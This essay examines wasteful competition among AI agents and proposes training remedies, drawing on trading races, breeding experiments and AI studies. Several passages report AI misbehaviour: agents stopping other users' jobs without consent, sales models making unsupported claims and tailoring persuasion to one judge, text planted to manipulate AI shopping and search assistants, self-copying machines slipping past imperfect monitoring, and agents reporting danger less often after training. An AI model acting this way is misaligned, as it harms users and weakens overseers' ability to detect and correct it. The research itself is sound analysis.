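In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to persuade a judge both with and without an opponent, which allows a sharper comparison. Two copies of a model based on Llama-3-8B defended different answers to a question about a short story, and one of the answers was correct. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted from it. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, and each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in that debater's answer. A second model, the consultant, learned to persuade the same judge without an opponent, and argued for the correct answer half the time.

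Both models became more persuasive. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge agreed with the consultant about half the time, up from 36%. But only the debater's training made the judge more accurate. When two copies of the fully trained debater argued, the judge picked the correct answer 4 percentage points more often than with the initial version.

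The two models also learned different tactics. By the end of training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words, while the consultant's contained 70% fewer, though the consultant's change was barely significant. 98% of the quotations in the consultant's second speech repeated ones from its first. Arnesen and colleagues then tried an unmodified GPT-4o as the judge. Versions of the debater that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (correlation 0.98). The correlation for the consultant was 0.51, so it had probably learned tactics that suited the original judge in particular.

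The sales experiment lacked a control in which the model trained without a rival. This experiment had something close to one, and the model that trained without a rival became less informative. That result weakens any general claim that competition for an audience makes models less truthful, but it doesn't show what would have happened in the sales experiment, where the audience had different information.

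Much of the advantage of debate came from hearing both sides. Averaged over training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% when it read two consultants together, one for each answer, and 77% with a debate. Neither of the paired consultants had seen the other's argument, so the rebuttals in a debate seemed to add little. Arnesen and colleagues also note that earlier studies of debate had mixed results, and that one found it more helpful for reading comprehension than for other reasoning tasks.

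### Why the results differ

Two equally trained debaters each win half their debates, just as two equally trained sellers each make half the sales. But unlike the sellers' extra effort, the debaters' extra effort benefits someone outside the contest. Similarly, the extra output of competing firms in Schaffer's model lowered their profits but benefited their customers.

The most likely reason is that a story usually contains more passages supporting the right answer than the wrong one, so the debater who is right can quote it more easily. Quotation then works like a costly signal. In contrast, one of El and Zou's trained models claimed, without support from the product description, that a protective smartwatch case was made from silicone. The seller of a bad case can make that claim as easily as the seller of a good one. Arnesen and colleagues similarly argue that if an easy tactic works equally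 well for true and false claims, rewarding it should not help a judge find the truth.

Deciding the winner objectively helps, but it isn't enough to prevent waste. The bargaining agents learned from agreed prices, with no audience to mislead, and still became worse at making deals. Unlike tic-tac-toe players, they could both lose, so an agent could learn to demand too much and destroy value that either side might have had. In a zero-sum game the total payoff is fixed, so players can waste only the effort of playing.

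Reasoning effort did not escalate in *SPIRAL*, at least over 400 training steps, even though the reward did not penalize longer reasoning. Liu and colleagues report that responses stayed at about 1,300 to 1,500 characters while scores on the reasoning tests rose.

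## AI agents competing in shared markets

Selection can continue after training ends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI systems: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. A business can meet all three without training anything. Suppose a software company runs sales agents for 20 competing shops, each with slightly different instructions. Every month it replaces the worst sellers' instructions with the best seller's. If total demand is fixed, an agent can sell more only by taking customers from the others. The copying therefore spreads instructions that win customers, whether by answering their questions better or by using an expensive way to reach them first.

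### The race for speed in automated trading

The best-measured race of this kind is between trading programs on stock exchanges. Cramton, Budish and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race on the design of the exchanges. An ordinary exchange treats time as continuous and processes requests one at a time, in order of arrival. Even when news reaches every firm at the same moment, the exchange must process one firm's request first, and that firm makes money.

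Suppose a market maker, a firm that constantly quotes prices to buy and sell, is offering 1,000 shares at £10.00 when public news raises their value to £10.02. Anyone who buys them at the old price gains £20. The market maker tries to cancel the offer while nine other firms try to buy. If all ten are equally fast, the market maker loses £20 nine times out of ten, and each of the other nine gains an average of £2 per race. If one of the nine becomes a few millionths of a second faster than everyone else, it gains £20 every time. Once its rivals catch up, each of the nine is back to an average of £2 per race, minus what it paid for the extra speed.

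Speed on this scale passes all three tests for a positional trait. Firms spend money on microwave links, undersea cables, specialised hardware, property next to exchanges and skilled engineers to get it. Market makers cover their losses by widening the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell, so investors pay more to trade.

*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary trading records leave out failed requests, so they don't show who lost a race. The researchers obtained every message to and from the exchange, including failed attempts to buy or cancel, for 350 of the largest companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

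Traders raced for shares in each of the top 100 companies an average of 537 times a day, or about once a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22% of trading volume in these companies. Six firms won 82% of the races. In about 4% of races, the winner's request had arrived slightly after the first loser's, because of small random delays inside the exchange. Since the earlier request nearly always won, these races are close to the extreme form of the Tullock contest, in which whoever is ahead always wins.

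Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races add about 0.53 basis points to the cost of other trades, or £53 on a trade of £1 million. Investors paid just over 3 basis points in total for the service market makers provide, so ending the races would reduce that cost by about 17%. The researchers see little reason for households saving for retirement to worry about the added cost, but it matters to large investors.

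Firms in these races compete for about £60 million a year in the UK and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. Some of this money becomes profit for the fastest firms, which is a transfer from investors rather than waste. The waste is what firms spend on being faster, which the study doesn't measure.

The move from human to electronic trading reduced trading costs, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Since then, firms have competed to trade faster, going from thousandths of a second to millionths and even billionths. The early speed gains probably helped investors, but the later ones mainly affect which firm wins.

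### Replacing the race with an auction

Cramton and colleagues propose that exchanges hold frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then carry out all the matching trades at a single price. In the example above, the market maker would usually have time to cancel its old offer. Being 10 microseconds faster would matter only if the interval happened to end within those 10 microseconds, which would happen in about one race in 10,000.

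If the market maker was slow and left the offer in place, the other nine firms would still have to compete for the shares, but on price. Their bids would push the price towards £10.02, so the market maker would lose little.

The Taiwan Stock Exchange provided a rare test of the reverse change when it switched from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. Effective spreads, a measure of what investors pay to trade, rose sharply that day and then stayed at about the new level, as the theory predicts. However, Citadel Securities, a trading firm with an interest in the answer, reports in *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) that bid-ask spreads fell after the switch and that the volume of shares on offer more than doubled. The switch coincided with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, so either result is hard to attribute to the new design.

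### Competing for an AI assistant's recommendation

When shoppers ask an AI assistant what to buy, sellers have a reason to write for the assistant. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this works. In the shopping tests, an assistant read roughly ten product descriptions and recommended the best five in order. The researchers used a language model to rewrite descriptions, for example by adding statistics or making them sound more authoritative. They ran similar tests with web pages that an assistant cites when it answers questions.

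With GPT-4o mini, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject improved an item's position by a statistically significant amount. The most effective method added a summary for the assistant at the top of the description, which moved retail products up by an average of 0.36 places. Placing an item's description first among those the assistant read moved the item up by 2.77 places. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no rewriting method helped significantly. Both models date from 2024, and newer assistants may respond differently.

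The benefit of rewriting shrank as more sellers did it and approached zero when all ten did, partly because ten products can't all move up a ranking. Rank is relative, so it doesn't show whether the new descriptions helped customers choose. Sellers spend writing and computing time, and the first to do so gain for a while. Buyers benefit only if the rewritten text is clearer or more accurate. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, recommends testing such methods with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of documents rewritten, because a test with one adopter can't predict what happens when everyone rewrites.

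Manipulating AI search services can leave sellers worse off. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, created web pages for four competing products, some with text designed to sway an AI search service. They asked Bing and Perplexity to recommend a product. A seller did better by using such text no matter how many rivals used it. But when sellers used it against each other, their products received fewer recommendations overall than when none did.

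Sellers that can manipulate recommendations face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, with invented figures, that two sellers share a market worth 100, and that manipulation costs 2 and always works. A seller that manipulates alone takes the whole market. If both do it, the recommendations become so poor that customers lose trust, and the market shrinks to 40.

| | Rival holds back | Rival manipulates |
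|---|---|---|
| **Seller holds back** | Seller earns 50 | Seller earns 0 |
| **Seller manipulates** | Seller earns 98 | Seller earns 18 |

Each seller earns more by manipulating, whatever the other does, so both manipulate and each earns 18 instead of 50. Together they lose 64, of which only 4 is spending on manipulation and the rest is lost business. Buyers lose too, because the recommendations no longer reflect which product suits them.

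*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) studies a similar game that repeats without end, in which sellers may hold back because they fear retaliation. Suppose that once either seller manipulates, both do so in every later round. With the figures above, a seller that manipulates first earns 98 once and 18 per round afterwards, instead of 50 per round. Holding back pays if the seller values the next round's money at 60% or more of this round's. Raising the cost of manipulation from 2 to 12 lowers that threshold to about 48%, in line with Hu's finding that high costs help to sustain restraint.

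Hu also finds that making manipulation less reliable can encourage it. If each attempt works only half the time, and the sellers split the market as usual when both attempts fail, a lone manipulator earns 73 on average and two manipulators earn 40.5 each. Breaking the truce earns less than before, but retaliation does much less damage, so the threshold for sustaining the truce rises from 60% to 71%. A partial defence could therefore break up a truce that would otherwise have held.

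In Hu's main model, each seller can see whether the other has manipulated. Real sellers usually see only their own rankings, traffic and the answers an assistant gives, so a truce would be harder to keep.

### Job applications

Applicants for a fixed number of jobs compete much like sellers who want the top recommendation. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) models research assistants who want places on PhD programmes. AI makes all of them more productive, so more of them have what used to count as a strong record. Suppose there are 10 places, and only applicants with strong records get in. If AI raises the number of strong applicants from 20 to 50, each strong applicant's chance of a place falls from 50% to 20%. The assistants can end up worse off even though they produce more.

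AI can also make applications less informative. Polished work used to suggest effort and ability, but applicants can now produce it with little of either. This resembles what would happen if weak animals could suddenly produce a demanding display as easily as strong ones. Applicants might spend less time on each application, but employers would learn less from it.

An employer that receives many similar applications may use an AI system to screen them, which gives applicants a reason to write for that system. Both sides then spend money and computing time on a process that creates no extra jobs. Applicants with the best tools gain, at least until others have the same tools. The employer benefits only if it hires better people, or hires equally good people more cheaply. Wang's model is theoretical and concerns one academic job market, so it provides no estimate of how often this happens.

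Competition for fixed places can escalate without AI, as it has in economics journals. Wang cites research by Card and DellaVigna, which found that submissions to the five leading journals nearly doubled between the 1970s and the early 2010s. The number of published articles fell, and the acceptance rate dropped from about 15% to 6%. The average published paper nearly tripled in length. Some of the extra pages contained checks that may have made the results more reliable, so not all the additional work was wasted.

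### Agents that share a budget or a queue

Researchers have begun to build simulated markets for AI agents, such as Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025). Some of the most detailed results, however, come from agents that share a resource without buying or selling. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent that served several users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. They tested five models on 77 scenarios in four settings:

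- Researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
- Programmers share a queue for testing code and adding it to a project before a deadline.
- Patients need urgent appointments at a clinic that is already fully booked.
- A group places a joint food order or makes a joint booking.

The table gives results for two models when team agents could message each other. For the first two settings, the score is a percentage of the best achievable result. For the clinic, it is the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who made way for them got a new one.

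| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, the researchers checked whether the final order or booking met one user's particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent met the request about twice as often as the teams did.

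Most of the evidence suggests that these losses come from poor coordination rather than rivalry. When the teams sharing a computing budget grew from 4 agents to 16, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%, an average of fewer than two agents per team. In a Tullock contest, each player also spends less as the number of players grows, but total spending rises. Larger teams did use more of the budget on jobs they never finished, but that can happen without rivalry when nobody decides which jobs matter most.

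The remedies also suggest that rivalry was not the main problem. In the clinic, agents often offered an urgent patient a later date or a place on a waiting list instead of moving a routine appointment. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, use information from other callers and book before ending the call. The teams' success rates rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, higher than the single agent's, although the patients were still competing for the same calendar. In the group orders, an agent often checked out before reading the others' messages. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 attempts and blocked checkout until the agent had read them, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% without the block.

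Some agents sharing the computing budget stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, which resembles the fighting over apples in Gathering. The GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never. But runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because it freed some of the budget for more valuable jobs. It harmed the users whose jobs were stopped, but there is no sign that it reduced the group's total.

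Agents can also waste a resource by leaving it idle. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose option A, chose option B, or waited. A group completed the maximum of eight jobs if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. In one test, the researchers added either the same number to all nine agents' prompts or a different number to each. For one model, agents requested A about as often with different numbers (158 of 216 choices) as with the same number (160). But different numbers changed the mix of choices within groups, and nine of the 24 groups given them completed all eight jobs. The agents had underused the resource because they chose too much alike, not because they were trying to outdo each other.

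Neither experiment copied the more successful agents, so the results don't show what selection would favour. If each user kept whichever agent got the most done for them, the habit of stopping other people's jobs could spread even where it reduced the total work the group got done.

### Waste and collusion

Agents that share a market can also learn to collude, which benefits the sellers instead of wasting their money. Hu cites a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing programs trained with reinforcement learning kept prices above the competitive level without communicating.

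In the earlier example of two sellers, each earned 900 at a price of 40. If each cuts output from 30 units to 22.5, the price rises to 55 and each earns 1,012.50. Together they gain 225, while their customers lose 787.50.

Cooperation between sellers can therefore be good or bad for customers. In Hu's model, sellers cooperate by not manipulating search results, which makes recommendations more reliable. If they cooperate on prices, customers pay more. Price collusion could also intensify a positional race. In the example, raising the price from 40 to 55 raises the profit on an extra sale from 30 to 45, so each seller has more reason to spend on winning a recommendation.

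### Machines that build copies of themselves

AI systems may one day compete to reproduce as well as to sell. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will tend to make selfish AI systems more common. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, examine how far markets can prevent this, using a standard economic model in which machines produce both goods for people and new machines.

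Each machine's software devotes the first *h* units of output to building new machines and the rest to goods. The new machines carry the same software, except when an occasional copying error changes *h*. Because every machine needs replacing after each round of production, a machine with *h* = 1 leaves exactly one successor. Firms can't alter the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine gets from a fixed total supply.

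Suppose that 100 machines produce 200 units. Half of the output replaces the machines and the other half goes to people, which is the most they can get under any arrangement. If machines with higher values of *h* spread, the number of machines grows until 300 machines share the same electricity and produce 300 units. Replacing the machines takes all 300 units, so people get nothing, just as the trees in the forest have no energy left for seeds. Each machine still leaves only one successor, so building extra copies is a positional trait.

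What happens depends on what buyers can tell about a machine:

- **Transparent machines.** If buyers know each machine's *h*, those that build too many copies can sell for nothing. A firm then has no reason to supply electricity for extra copies, and such machines don't spread. This works only if prices differ in this way. If all machines sold for the same price, self-copying ones would still take over.
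- **Opaque machines.** If buyers can't tell machines apart, every machine gets the same price and the same electricity. Any machine with *h* above 1 leaves more copies than the rest. The only stable outcome is the one in which people get nothing.
- **Partly transparent machines.** Buyers see how many machines a given machine built, but with a random error of up to *a* in either direction. Ely and Szentes prove that the outcome is the same as for opaque machines, however small the error.

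The last result is surprising, and the proof depends on very small changes in *h*. Assume the worst case for a self-copying machine, in which buyers destroy all its copies whenever the observed number is too high to have come from a normal machine. On average, the machine then leaves at least

*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

surviving copies, where *G*(*y*) is the probability that the error is no more than *y*.

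Suppose the limit on the error, *a*, is 0.1, and errors become steadily rarer towards that limit. A machine with *h* = 1.01 is detected only when the error is above 0.09, which happens 0.5% of the time. It therefore leaves at least 1.01 × 0.995 = 1.005 copies, and its descendants slowly take over. Halving the excess in *h* halves the number of extra copies but cuts the chance of detection to a quarter, so a small enough excess spreads however accurate the observations are.

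Better monitoring may still greatly delay the spread of self-copying machines. In this example, the theorem guarantees that they double in number relative to the others within about 140 generations. If the largest possible error is 0.01 instead of 0.1, it guarantees this only within about 14,000 generations. They could spread faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The proof also requires large errors to become gradually rarer. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, the machine with *h* = 1.01 would be detectable 5% of the time, and the formula would guarantee only 0.96 copies. The machine might still spread if buyers treated suspicious copies less harshly, but the proof would no longer show it.

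Another assumption is that buyers can't recognise an altered copy. A company can check whether a copy of a program matches the original exactly, even if nobody understands how the program works. This would catch the copying errors in the model, but it wouldn't help when a developer deliberately releases a new version whose behaviour they can't fully predict.

The model also assumes that machines can program their successors, and this assumption most affects how well it fits today's AI. *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, argues that people use foresight when choosing AI systems and may prefer traits such as docility and obedience, so even a ruthless market might not favour selfish systems. But the firms in Ely and Szentes's model would also pay less for self-copying machines if they could identify them. Foresight helps only with traits buyers or developers can detect. The two works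 therefore disagree less than they seem to, and *The Selfish Machine* accepts that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be gravely dangerous. Ely and Szentes point to the use of AI to train other AI as an early, less literal form of the process they describe.

### What customers gain from rivalry

Despite these examples, much of the evidence supports the view that competition between firms lowers prices and improves products. In the models described earlier, when sellers copied the most profitable firm, prices fell and customers gained more than the sellers lost. In Ely and Szentes's model, competition can give people as many goods as possible, provided buyers can identify wasteful machines.

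The reply is weaker when firms compete on something customers don't want more of. Investors benefit from better prices, but not from one trading firm being a microsecond faster than its rival. Similarly, text that makes an assistant recommend a worse camera doesn't help shoppers the way a better camera would. Both kinds of competition can occur in the same market, so a general finding that rivalry benefits customers doesn't show that all the spending was useful. In London, electronic trading made investing cheaper, but the races for speed offset part of that saving.

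Frequent batch auctions would remove most of the reward for speed and leave trading firms competing on price. A similar change for shopping assistants would base recommendations more on facts that a seller can't improve by rewriting the product description, such as test results or return rates. Sellers would then have more reason to spend money on improving the product, although they might try to fake the new measures.

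## Ways to train and select agents that waste less

A developer who trains competing agents chooses how to score them, which ones to copy and which opponents they face. Each of these choices can increase or reduce waste.

Farming shows how much the choice of score matters. According to *Evolutionary and ecological perspectives on the wheat phenotype* (Sadras, 2021), farmers measured yield as seeds harvested per seed sown until the end of the eighteenth century. A plant can do well on this measure by taking light and nutrients from its neighbours, so farmers ended up with tall, branching plants with large roots. Today they measure yield per area of land, which doesn't increase when one plant takes resources from another.

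### Charging agents for effort

When a score leaves out the cost of effort, the simplest remedy is to subtract it. The charge can also be higher than the true cost. In the two-player raffle for a prize of 100, suppose the score subtracts *t* points per unit of effort. A player that spends *x* against a rival's *y* then has an expected score of

100 × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *t* × *x*.

Players that each maximise this score spend 25/*t*. Players selected by rank spend 50/*t*.

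| Points charged per unit of effort | Effort per player if each maximises its own score | Effort per player under selection by rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 250 | 500 |
| 1 (the true cost) | 25 | 50 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 5 |

With *n* players, a charge of *n*/(*n* − 1) times the true cost cancels the extra spending that comes from selection by rank. For two players, that is twice the true cost. The charge itself uses up nothing, because it is only a number in the training program.

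The scores don't show the saving. A self-interested player scores 25 in every row, because its effort falls as fast as the charge rises. The developer therefore has to measure effort separately, and the method often fails at this step. If a program charges for the length of an agent's answers but not for its web searches, the agent has a reason to search more and write less. The program also can't charge for any effort that the developer can't measure.

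A charge also discourages useful effort. All the effort in a raffle is wasted, but an agent that spends longer checking its code may write better code. Charging more than the true cost makes sense only when extra effort mostly moves a prize from one agent to another. The sumo wrestlers whose early reward never faded learned little more than to stand, which may be an example of a charge that was too high.

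### Caps and lotteries

A developer can instead cap the contested trait. If neither player in the raffle can spend more than 10, both spend 10 and each nets 40, whether they maximise their own payoffs or the program selects them by rank. Without the cap, players who maximise their own payoffs net 25 each, and players selected by rank net nothing. AlphaStar's limit on actions was a cap of this kind, although its purpose was fairness to human players.

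Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, give an example from professional ice hockey. Many players did not want to wear helmets because they feared losing their competitive edge. The league then made everyone wear one, which protected players without putting any of them at a disadvantage.

Agents can get around a cap, much as they can a charge, by moving their effort to something it doesn't cover. Caps are also cruder, because a limit of 10 units of effort stops an agent that could do valuable work with 20. Under a charge, that agent could continue as long as the work was worth the charge.

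Another option is to make winning depend less on effort. Tiokhin and colleagues discuss awarding research grants partly by lottery, which in formal models can reduce the competition that rewards less rigorous work. In the raffle, suppose a coin toss decides whether the players compete for the prize or one of them receives it at random. Effort now matters only half the time, so self-interested players spend 12.5 each instead of 25. But half the prizes then go to players regardless of merit. A training program that copied agents at random half the time would also spread useful skills more slowly.

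### Testing agents alone and inspecting their work

Selecting agents on an absolute task, with no rivals present, removes the reward for positional traits.

Egg producers found a limit to this approach. They couldn't tell which hen in a shared cage had laid an egg, so some breeders moved their hens into individual cages to measure each hen's output. The animal scientist William Muir recalls in Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016) that these breeders made little progress, because farms kept hens in groups. A hen that pecks its cage mates can't harm them when it lives alone, so the test couldn't detect the pecking. Solitary tests also can't detect blocking by a racing agent that does it only near other cars, so they stop rewarding the habit but don't select against it.

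Developers can also inspect quality or behaviour directly. If a judge can see how good a product is, sellers have less need for costly signals of quality. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that selected hens by counting how often they pecked others' feathers. Pecking fell significantly within three generations. But Ellen and colleagues consider this method too slow for commercial breeding, and it ignores inherited differences in how likely a hen is to be pecked.

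Checking claims at random takes less work than checking them all. Suppose a false claim gains a sales agent 2 points on average, and the developer checks one claim in 20. The penalty for a false claim must then exceed 40 points to make lying unprofitable. This works only if the checker can recognise a false claim. A checker can also do harm. In the debate experiment, the fair judge made models less combative but halved their accuracy on search questions.

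### Breeding hens by the cage

Another approach is to keep the contest but select whole groups by their joint result. The best-known test used hens, which may peck their cage mates to death. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment, begun in 1982, in which Muir housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a group.

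Yearly mortality among the hens fell from 68% in generation 2 to 8.8% in generation 6. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days a year, with most of the improvement coming by the third generation. Yearly egg production per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer, since the daily laying rate rose only from 52% to 68%.

For comparison, Muir kept an unselected line in single-bird cages, where mortality in generation 6 was 9.1%. The group-selected hens therefore survived about as well in shared cages as the unselected hens did alone.

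Popular accounts add a second line, bred from the best layer in each cage, which became so violent that only three of nine hens in one cage survived. Prosocial World gives this version, but it is hard to reconcile with Muir's remark in the same interview that nobody could tell which hen in a shared cage had laid an egg. Muir's 1996 report instead uses the unselected line for comparison. In a later paper, however, Muir states that individual selection from the same stock reduced survival.

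Ellen and colleagues explain why selecting individuals can backfire. In a group of *n* animals, the total effect of one animal's genes is

effect on itself + (*n* − 1) × average effect on each group mate.

Suppose a hen in a cage of nine has genes that add 20 eggs to its own total but reduce the total of each of its eight cage mates by 5. The genes change the cage's total by 20 − 40 = −20 eggs. Selecting the best individual layers would favour this hen, but selecting the best cages would count against it.

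Ellen and colleagues used genetic measurements from crossbred hens to predict how one generation of selection would change survival. Choosing the longest-lived individuals from cages of unrelated hens would shorten average survival by 8.1 days. Choosing whole cages would lengthen it by 10.5 days if the hens were unrelated and by 24.1 days if they were full sisters.

Group selection works better when group members are related, because relatives tend to share traits and so groups differ more from each other. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) tested this in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, using cages of 16 quail. In one line, all the quail in a cage had the same father, and in the other, no two did. They selected both lines for body weight with the same statistical method. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family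 groups, compared with 0.13 grams in the mixed groups. Mortality was also lower in the family groups, at 6.6% compared with 8.5%. An aggressive quail that lives with relatives is likely to have aggressive cage mates, so its own weight reflects some of the harm its genes do to others.

### Shorter cereals and smaller roots

The Green Revolution of the 1960s spread high-yielding crops, including short cereals. *Kin selection theory and the design of cooperative crops* (Biernaskie, 2022) describes these cereals as a case of selection for weak competitors. Taller, leafier rice easily outcompetes the dwarf varieties in a mixed field, but the dwarf varieties produce more grain when grown alone. Breeders mainly wanted plants that wouldn't fall over when heavily fertilised, so the reduction in wasteful competition was largely a side effect.

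Biernaskie uses a simple model to show how similarity within a group affects waste. Let *x* be a plant's competitiveness, between 0 and 1, and *y* the average in its group. The plant's seed production is proportional to

(*x*/*y*) × (1 − *y*).

The first part is the plant's share of the group's resources. The second is the group's productivity, which falls as its members compete harder. The stable level of competitiveness is 1 − *R*, where *R* measures how closely the plants in a group resemble each other, counting each plant's resemblance to itself. In a group of ten unrelated plants, *R* is 0.1, so competitiveness settles at 0.9 and the group produces only a tenth of what it could. If all ten are identical, *R* is 1, and competition and its waste disappear.

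Vain, Semchenko and colleagues (2026) deliberately applied group selection to cereals in *Group Selection has the Potential to Increase Yield and Resource Use Efficiency*. They started with the most productive of 18 oat crosses and of 20 barley crosses, and sowed each in eight to ten plots, about a third more densely than usual to make the plants interact. They then sowed the next generation with seed from whichever plot produced the most protein, and repeated this for eight generations, alternating between a greenhouse in winter and a field in summer.

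In the field, both crops ended with less root and higher yields than in their first summer, as we would expect if the original plants had been growing more root than the group needed. The plants also became taller, which doesn't suggest weaker competition for light, though they had more straw for their height and so were sturdier.

The evidence that group selection caused the higher yields is weaker. The gains slowed over time, and yields in the greenhouse fell. Compared with commercial varieties grown nearby in the same years, the barley improved but the oats showed no significant trend. Vain and colleagues also did not breed comparison lines from the same starting material by selecting individual plants or choosing plots at random. They acknowledge that the changes could have come partly from chance or from other genetic effects of crossing two varieties.

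### Copying whole groups of agents

A training program could apply the same method to AI agents:

1. Form groups, each made up of copies of one agent or of agents that always work together.
2. Give each group a shared task and record its total output, minus the resources it used.
3. Replace the agents in the worst groups with copies of those in the best.
4. Alter the copies slightly, making the same change throughout a group if its members are meant to be identical.

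Ordinary self-play uses copies of the same agent, but it tests an altered agent against an unaltered copy, so a change that merely takes points from the copy still looks like an improvement. To remove that advantage, the training program would have to make the change in both players and score them together.

The group's total also has to measure something other than winning. Ellen and colleagues point out that selection can't raise animals' average success in one-on-one fights, because every fight has one winner and one loser. Two agents playing chess likewise always share one point per game, so their total could only measure how much computing time they used.

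If groups compete with each other, group selection can shift the waste from competition within groups to competition between them. Tiokhin and colleagues warn that larger cooperative groups can harm their rivals more effectively. In the capture-the-flag experiment, for example, teammates had good reason to cooperate, but one team could still win only if the other lost.

Group selection also requires more testing, because a thousand agents in groups of ten give only a hundred scores to compare. Copying whole groups reduces variety too, much as selecting whole families of animals leads to inbreeding. Muir and colleagues calculate that quail breeders could get nearly the best results by putting 20% of the weight on the group's performance and the rest on the individual's, with less inbreeding than under pure group selection. The best weighting for AI agents could be quite different.

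Progress may also be slow. Biernaskie notes that group selection in crops has taken decades and that uniform crops are more vulnerable to pests and disease. A population of identical agents could share a weakness in the same way, and one opponent or one unusual task could expose it.

### Rewarding agents for the group's result

In reinforcement learning, a developer can reward agents for their group's total without copying groups. This removes the incentive to take from teammates but creates two new problems.

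Sharing rewards can lead to free-riding. Suppose ten agents share their rewards equally, and a job earns the group 1 point, but the agent that does it loses 0.2 points for the effort. That agent's share of the reward is only 0.1 points, so it does better by leaving the work to others.

Rewarding every agent with the full total would fix that incentive, but not the problem of credit assignment, which is working out whose actions produced the result. If ten agents contribute independently and their contributions vary equally, each agent's own work accounts for only a tenth of the variation in its reward. An agent can learn to be lazy because its reward often rises when it does nothing.

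*SocialJax* (2025), a set of games for testing cooperation, measures how much of their rewards agents need to exchange to get good results. Every game required some exchange. But the researchers warn that a fully common reward makes it harder for agents to learn which of their actions helped. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) likewise describes simply maximising the joint reward as ineffective, and instead gives agents preferences for altruism and fairness.

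*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) combined individual learning with group selection. Five agents at a time played Cleanup, in which apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river, or Harvest, in which picking apples too fast stops them growing back. Each agent had its own policy, but all five learned from the same internal reward, which depended on how everyone was doing. The program selected policies by each agent's own score and internal rewards by the group's score.

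Wang and colleagues report that this method solved both dilemmas without hand-designed internal rewards. It partly avoids the free-riding problem because an agent's own score still determines whether its policy survives. The researchers also tried selecting internal rewards by individual scores, which evolutionary theory predicts will not produce altruism when agents meet at random. They compared individual with group selection but did not test rewards for being ahead of others.

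*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) shows that a purely collective reward can work for language models. One model plays a chief executive and up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. Training gives them all the same credit for the final result, without estimating who contributed what, and a time limit gives them a reason to work in parallel. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. Free-riding may have been less of a problem because all the agents run on the same model, so a lazy habit in one would tend to appear in all.

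The organisations mainly saved time. When a single agent could write as much as a whole organisation, it recovered about four-fifths of the organisation's advantage but took about three times as long. These comparisons are of ways to organise work, so they don't show whether agents waste less under a collective reward than under an individual one.

The training also made the agents less likely to report danger to humans in tests involving a takeover and a cyberattack, though they still refused to take part. Zarov and colleagues suspect this was because nothing in training rewarded reporting, but they didn't test that explanation. A group's total can leave out benefits to outsiders, just as a win rate leaves out the effort spent on winning.

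One way to improve credit assignment is to compare a team's results with and without a given member. Tiokhin and colleagues describe a similar statistic in ice hockey, plus-minus, which compares how a team does with a player on and off the ice. For AI agents, the comparison requires extra runs, and the result may depend on who else is on the team.

### Choosing opponents

A larger pool of opponents can reduce spite, and a more varied pool helps against overfitting and cycling. But neither brings spending below what self-interested players choose, which is 25 each in the raffle. Training extra opponents also takes computing time.

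Developers can also choose opponents by how cooperative they are. In another version of their experiment, Wang and colleagues matched cooperative agents with each other and uncooperative agents with each other. An agent that took from others would then tend to meet agents that did the same. In terms of Biernaskie's model, this raises *R* even if the agents are unrelated.

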